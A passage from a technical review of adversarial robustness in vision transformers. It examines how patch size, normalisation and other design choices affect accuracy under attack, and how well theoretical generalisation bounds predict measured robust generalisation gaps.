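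They ranked all models by accuracy with and without noise, and counted a model as more robust if its rank improved with noise. By this measure, models with larger patches are more robust. The table shows three versions of ViT-B with the same pre-training on ImageNet-21k and 224-pixel images.

| Patch size | Tokens | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with noise | Share of accuracy kept | Places gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
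| 8 | 784 | 85.80 | 73.50 | 86% | 27 |
| 16 | 196 | 84.53 | 71.19 | 84% | 65 |
| 32 | 49 | 80.71 | 65.31 | 81% | 327 |

The model with the smallest patches has the highest accuracy under noise and loses the least accuracy. It rises few places in the ranking because it already ranked 145th without noise, while the model with 32-pixel patches started at 719th and had much more room to rise. In every published pair that differs only in patch size, the model with smaller patches is more accurate under noise, so these results do not support choosing larger patches.

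The evidence on resolution fits the study's conclusion better. With 16-pixel patches and the same pre-training, ViT-B has 70.89 per cent accuracy under noise at 384 pixels, slightly less than at 224, even though its clean accuracy is higher at 384. The same change lowers ViT-Ti's accuracy under noise by almost 10 points. Smaller patches and larger images both add tokens but have opposite effects here, so the token count alone cannot explain either result.

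Kim, Kawano and colleagues also prove that a smoothing filter of k × k pixels reduces the energy of random noise by a factor proportional to k². If patch embedding smooths the image in this way, doubling the patch side would cut the noise energy to a quarter. They checked the smoothing assumption on simple averaging and Gaussian filters, but a trained patch matrix does not necessarily smooth. The ViT-B/16 matrix maps 768 input values to 768 output values, so it can preserve all the fine detail.

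Even a perfect smoothing filter gives no such protection against an l-infinity attack. Random changes partly cancel in an average, but an attacker can shift every pixel in the patch by ε in the same direction, which shifts the average by ε for any patch size.

### Input normalisation

One result from the noise study does apply to attacks. Before the first layer, a network usually subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. If the rest of the network has a Lipschitz constant K, the whole network's constant is at most K/σ, where σ is the smallest of these standard deviations. Many supervised vision transformers use 0.5, while CLIP models use values as low as 0.261. For the same K, the bound for CLIP is 1.91 times as large.

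However, K can change. The patch matrix comes directly after the normalisation, so doubling its weights exactly cancels doubling σ. The constants can therefore affect robustness only through how the network trains or the pretrained weights it starts from.

The fine-tuning results fit this. On a dataset of pet photographs, changing the constants of OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 to 0.5 raised its accuracy under noise from 70.2 to 77.3 per cent. The same change in a supervised ViT-B/16 raised accuracy only from 88.2 to 89.2 per cent, although the bound improves by the same factor for both models. Kim, Kawano and colleagues did not attack the models, so the effect on adversarial robustness is unknown.

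### Layer normalisation, position, pooling and MLP ratio

Cheng and colleagues tested layer normalisation under attack. Their adversarially trained ViT reached 51.45 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with it and 51.12 per cent without. In three other versions with added convolutions, removing it changed accuracy by between −1.9 and +1.3 points. On ImageNet, however, none of their models converged without it, so layer normalisation seems to matter mainly because it makes training possible. In Croce and Hein's modified ResNet, replacing batch normalisation, which uses statistics from many images at once, with layer normalisation raised l-infinity accuracy from 31.5 to 34.0 per cent but lowered clean accuracy by 2 points.

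None of the studies discussed here isolates the effect of positional encoding, final pooling or MLP ratio on the adversarial robustness of an image-classifying vision transformer. For positional encoding, the closest comparison is between ViT and CPVT in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues. CPVT computes its position information from the tokens instead of learning one fixed vector per position. The two models are similar in size (9.8 and 9.5 million parameters). After normal training, CPVT is 3.6 points more accurate on clean images. After adversarial training, it is 1.3 points less accurate under AutoAttack and 0.8 points less accurate in the worst case. These small differences do not suggest a large effect, but the models may differ in other ways. He and Xing found an extra generalisation gap with trained position vectors, but they studied in-context regression, where position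 carries no useful information.

A standard vision transformer either reads the class token or averages all tokens after the last block. Cheng and colleagues average the tokens in every version, so their results cannot show whether this helps. In the noise study, average pooling in the stem of ResNet-50 gave higher test accuracy under noise than max pooling on all five datasets, by 0.7 to 15.8 points. Averaging k values also reduces the largest possible effect of an l2 change by a factor of √k, while max pooling does not. This advantage disappears under an l-infinity attack, because the output of either kind of pooling can shift by the full ε.

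The MLP ratio has the least evidence. Cheng and colleagues removed the MLP that follows the last transformer block, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 51.45 to 37.45 per cent. But clean accuracy also fell by 24 points, and the experiment removed the classifier's final layers, whereas changing the MLP ratio resizes the feed-forward layer in every block. The benchmark of 3,000 transformers varied the MLP ratio but tested robustness only to distribution shift. A direct test would also have to account for model size, since lowering the ratio from 4 to 2 removes a third of the weights in the blocks. Comparing the smaller model with both the original and a deeper or wider version that matches the original's size would show whether the ratio itself matters.

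## How well do the bounds predict measured robustness?

A bound can be correct and still not help in choosing a design. It works as a guarantee only if it limits the error to less than 100 per cent, and it can rank trained models only if it is larger for models with a larger gap between training and test robustness. But designers mostly want a bound to predict whether that gap will grow or shrink when a single parameter, such as depth, changes.

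A bound that passes one of these tests may fail the others. Bounds of 5,000 and 6,000 per cent guarantee nothing but may still rank two models correctly. A bound can also rank models well because it reflects differences in their training, yet wrongly predict the effect of depth on robustness.

### Guaranteeing an error below 100 per cent

According to *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), most generalisation bounds are vacuous when calculated for real networks, even without an attacker. The PAC-Bayesian robust bound is also too loose to predict measured robustness, since it exceeds 10⁹ for VGG networks.

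Xiao and colleagues mention one exception, a non-vacuous robust bound that Mustafa and colleagues published in 2023. It applies to stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random from a learned distribution, whereas a standard vision transformer has fixed weights.

Comparing the sizes of two bounds can also mislead. A 2018 bound by Farnia and colleagues limits the gap under a one-step gradient attack, but it becomes infinite if the gradient of the loss can be arbitrarily small. The bound by Xiao and colleagues is smaller, even though it covers the strongest possible attack, which produces a larger measured gap.

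In *Concave Certificates*, Chu (2026) tries to remove the network's size from the bound. Chu puts the dimensions of the language model GPT-3 (96 layers and a width of 12,288) into older bounds for feed-forward networks. With a billion training samples, the factor that depends on size is about 365 for clean inputs and about 8.13 for the complexity that an attack adds, while Chu's own factor is 0.998.

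All three numbers leave out the weight norms. Chu's bound for feed-forward networks multiplies the norms of all the layers, so it still depends on depth. If each of 96 layers had a largest singular value of 1.1, the product would be about 9,400.

The 0.998 is also N^(−1/n), where N is the number of samples and n is the input dimension. It describes how far the training sample may be from the true distribution, and halving it would take 2^12,288 times as many samples. In the bound on the complexity added by an attack, the corresponding quantity is the attack budget, which does not shrink with more data.

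Chu's method does improve the treatment of layer normalisation. This operation divides a vector by the typical size of its entries, with a small constant c added under the square root to avoid division by zero. Its Lipschitz constant is 1/√c, or 1,000 for c = 10⁻⁶. Chu instead limits the change in the output, for an input change of length t, to

t / √(t²/4n + c)

where n is now the length of the vector. This never exceeds 2√n. For a token of width 768 and t = 1, the limit is 55 instead of 1,000. But a normalised token is only about 27.7 long, so a change of 55 could turn it into its exact opposite. Chu derives a similar limit for attention, but does not train a transformer.

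### Ranking trained models

In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) tested how well many complexity measures rank models by their robust generalisation gap. They trained 1,344 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, using ResNet-18 and two WideResNets (WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10). They used normal training, plain adversarial training, TRADES and the related method MART, and also varied the number of attack steps, the optimiser, the batch size, augmentation, extra data and early stopping.

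They then attacked both the training and the test images with ten-step PGD at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The gap between training and test accuracy under attack ranged from 0 to 70 percentage points. Some networks classified every attacked training image correctly, but none exceeded 65 per cent accuracy on the attacked test images.

They compared each measure with the gap using Kendall's rank correlation. Apart from ties, this is the share of model pairs that the measure ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly. A value of 0 is no better than chance, and 0.35 means that about two thirds of the pairs are ranked correctly.

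The next table gives these correlations. "Same architecture" is the average of the correlations within each of the three architectures. "Only architecture differs" is the average of the correlations within each group of three models with identical training settings.

| Measure | Sign expected for the gap | Gap, all models | Gap, same architecture | Gap, only architecture differs | Robust test accuracy, all models |
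|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | + | −0.03 | – | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Product of largest singular values | + | −0.13 | 0.03 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Product of Frobenius norms | + | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Distance from starting weights | + | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Path norm | + | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | + | −0.23 | −0.24 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| Gradient with respect to the image | + | −0.42 | −0.42 | −0.36 | −0.17 |
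| Average margin on attacked training images | − | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The product of the layers' largest singular values, which appears in both robust bounds for deep networks, predicts the gap poorly. Its correlation with the gap has the wrong sign across all models and is close to zero within one architecture. The product of Frobenius norms (each the square root of a layer's summed squared weights) does better within one architecture. The path norm, computed by squaring every weight, feeding the network an image of ones and summing the outputs, is the best predictor among the norm measures. Its correlation with the gap rises to 0.63 among models with a fairly low training loss under attack.

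Kim and colleagues tested these quantities separately. The full PAC-Bayesian bound combines singular values, Frobenius norms and a margin, and might rank the models differently.

Xiao and colleagues suggested that adversarial training widens the gap by changing the weight norms, and one result partly supports this. When only the training method differed, the gap had a correlation of 0.48 with the product of Frobenius norms and 0.15 with the product of singular values.

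The strongest correlation in the table has the opposite sign to the one the theory predicts. In the bounds, a larger margin means a smaller gap, but models with larger average margins on attacked training images had larger gaps. Arithmetic explains part of this. No model exceeded 65 per cent on the test set, so a model with 100 per cent on the training set must have a gap of at least 35 points. Any measure of how well a model fits the attacked training images will therefore tend to increase with the gap.

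Kim and colleagues conclude that increasing the margin beyond a certain point harms robust generalisation, and *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index* (2024) repeats this interpretation. The correlation between the margin and the robust generalisation gap is weak evidence for it, because larger margins also correlate with higher robust test accuracy. Better evidence is that the models with high robust test accuracy had moderate training loss under attack, between 0.5 and 1.0, rather than the lowest.

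The two sensitivity measures also correlate with the gap in the opposite direction from what the bounds predict. Less sensitive models had larger gaps but higher robust test accuracy. Wu and Li advise reducing the network's derivatives with respect to the pixels, which they report improved robust generalisation on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with that advice if the goal is accuracy under attack, but they give no reason to expect a smaller gap.

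Wu and Li also point out that the gradient of the loss can be small because the loss is small, even if the network's own derivatives are large. The gradient measure may therefore partly reflect how well a model fits its training data. This cannot fully explain the correlation, which was still −0.35 among models with almost the same training loss under attack.

Weight norms add little to predictions of the gap once the training loss under attack is known. Kim and colleagues predicted the gap from that loss and one other measure, using only models with a fairly low loss. The predictions explained 87 or 88 per cent of the variation in the gap when the other measure was a weight norm, and 86 per cent when it was one of the least useful measures. The same method with a weight norm explained only 7 to 14 per cent of the variation in robust test accuracy.

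They also examined more than 100 published models from RobustBench, including some transformers. The margin and gradient measures again correlated with the gap on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The path norm did not, with correlations of 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on CIFAR-100, although the CIFAR-100 correlation rose to 0.55 among models with the same architecture. They reported no separate result for the transformers.

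### Predicting the effect of a design change

The norm measures work best when the architecture stays the same, so they don't help someone choose an architecture. When only the architecture differed, the network with more parameters had the larger gap in just over half of the pairs. The product of singular values ranked more pairs incorrectly than correctly.

The logarithm of the product of Frobenius norms is roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet-18 and 140 to 200 for WRN-28-10. The product therefore ranks practically every WRN-28-10 above every ResNet-18, regardless of their gaps.

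Kim and colleagues stress that the correlations vary widely between groups, with standard deviations of 0.44 to 0.59 for the measures in the table. But with only three models per group, even correlations between random rankings would have a standard deviation of 0.64. Averages over 448 groups are much more precise than the individual correlations, so the near-zero results for size are informative, at least for these three architectures.

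Among models with almost the same training loss under attack, the correlation between the number of parameters and the gap was −0.23. Larger networks therefore tended to have slightly smaller gaps, the opposite of what parameter counting predicts.

Chu varied the design more directly, using a small convolutional network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits with one-step attacks. The standard version has four layers, and its largest fully connected layer has 1,024 units. Chu changed one thing at a time: the size of that layer, the number of layers (2, 4 or 6) or the number of pixels (196, 784 or 3,136), with ten runs per setting and attacks under three norms.

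Chu reports that the gap between training and test accuracy did not increase sharply with depth or width. If all singular values were 1 and the other norms stayed fixed, the PAC-Bayesian bound would grow about fivefold between two and six layers. The result suggests that the bound's dependence on depth poorly predicts how the gap changes in this network, though it does not refute the bound. Chu did not compare the gaps with the norms of the trained weights, and the description of the experiment does not make clear whether the accuracies are for clean or attacked images.

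The result for image size is harder to reconcile with Chu's theory. The networks with 196 pixels had larger gaps than those with 3,136, but the factor N^(−1/n) rises from 0.965 to 0.998 between those sizes, so the predicted change is small and in the opposite direction. Chu considers the result consistent with a bound that has no separate penalty for dimension.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) released data on many more designs in *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (NAS is neural architecture search, the automatic selection of a network design). The data include the clean and robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks from NAS-Bench-201, a standard collection of small networks that combine convolutions, pooling and skip connections. The collection contains no transformers.

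They also derive a generalisation theory for clean and robust accuracy from the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly two images affect a network's output when its weights change slightly. For very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training, the kernel stays nearly constant, which makes training much easier to analyse. Because the kernel depends on the architecture, it can be used to compare designs before training them. However, this analysis assumes that the weights hardly move, which may not hold for the finite networks that people train in practice.

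None of the studies discussed here calculates a bound for adversarially trained vision transformers of different depths or widths and compares it with their robust generalisation gaps. For transformers, the closest match between a predicted and a measured gap is He and Xing's result on trained position vectors, but their task was in-context regression. The sparsity study included vision transformers but compared sparsity with worst-case accuracy instead of the gap. The experiments on benign overfitting varied the data and the attack, but not model size.

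### Why agreement is hard to establish

Most architecture studies report robust accuracy only on test images, so their results do not show how the gap between training and test accuracy changes from one model to another. In the series by Singh and colleagues, for example, robust test accuracy rose from 39.2 per cent for ViT-S to 50.0 per cent for ViT-B. If robust training accuracy had been 45 per cent for ViT-S and 70 per cent for ViT-B, the gap would have grown from 5.8 points to 20. If it had been 55 per cent for ViT-B instead, the gap would have shrunk to 5 points.

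Another problem is that weight norms can change without changing what the network computes. Batch normalisation, for instance, rescales the output of a convolution, so doubling the convolution's weights has almost no effect on the result. In attention, doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every score the same. *Position* (2025), a paper on unattacked networks, argues that a good measure should stay the same under such rescaling. It finds that modest changes to the training set-up can alter many measures considerably even when generalisation barely changes.

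The same paper also describes one bound that avoids this fragility but is so stable that it cannot reflect how the training procedure affects generalisation.

Bounds also have to hold for every function in a class, not just the trained network. The class may include a network that has memorised its training images, and the bound must cover it even if training never produces it. Wu and Li try to reduce this problem by restricting the class to networks whose average derivatives on the training images stay below a limit, as they do when training penalises those derivatives. However, the limit depends on the training data, and the standard theorem needs a class fixed in advance. One remedy is to prove the bound for a series of limits beforehand, then use the smallest limit that the trained network satisfies.

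Even a correct bound on the right network limits a different quantity from the measured gap, because it assumes a perfect attacker and usually counts training images with a small margin as errors.

### A fair experiment

A useful test would start from one vision transformer and change each design parameter separately. For CIFAR-10, the starting model could have 12 blocks, a width of 384, 6 heads, an MLP ratio of 4 and 4-pixel patches. Halving and doubling each of these five values would give ten more models. Changing the width or the number of heads also changes the head dimension, so comparing those two sets of models would help separate the effects of width, head count and head dimension.

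All 11 models should have the same training data, augmentation, optimiser settings and number of epochs. Since one recipe may suit some sizes better than others, the whole set should be trained at least twice, for example once with plain adversarial training and once with TRADES. Five random seeds per model would bring the total to 110 runs, far fewer than the 1,344 networks of Kim and colleagues. If the gap varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.44 points, small enough to detect changes of one point or more.

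The experimenters should run AutoAttack on the test images and on an equally large sample of unaugmented training images. They should report both accuracies at several points during training to catch robust overfitting. They should also compare the models at the same training loss under attack, because otherwise a measure could appear to predict the effect of depth when it only reflects how well each model fits its training data.

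The bounds should be calculated from the trained weights. The scale parameters of layer normalisation should first be merged into the matrices that follow, and the query and key matrices multiplied together. No published robust bound covers a full vision transformer, so the candidates would have to be approximations, such as the product of layer factors from Trauger and Tewari's clean bound. Parameter count and training loss under attack would serve as baselines, since a bound that predicts robustness no better than they do adds little.

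The test is whether the bound and the measured gap move in the same direction for each of the ten changes. If the comparisons were independent, random guessing would get at least nine of the ten right about 1 per cent of the time, but they all share the same starting model, so the true probability is somewhat different. The results for each recipe should also be reported separately. When *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* compared 24 measures on unattacked CIFAR-10 and SVHN images, none was reliable in every setting, and averages hid some failures.
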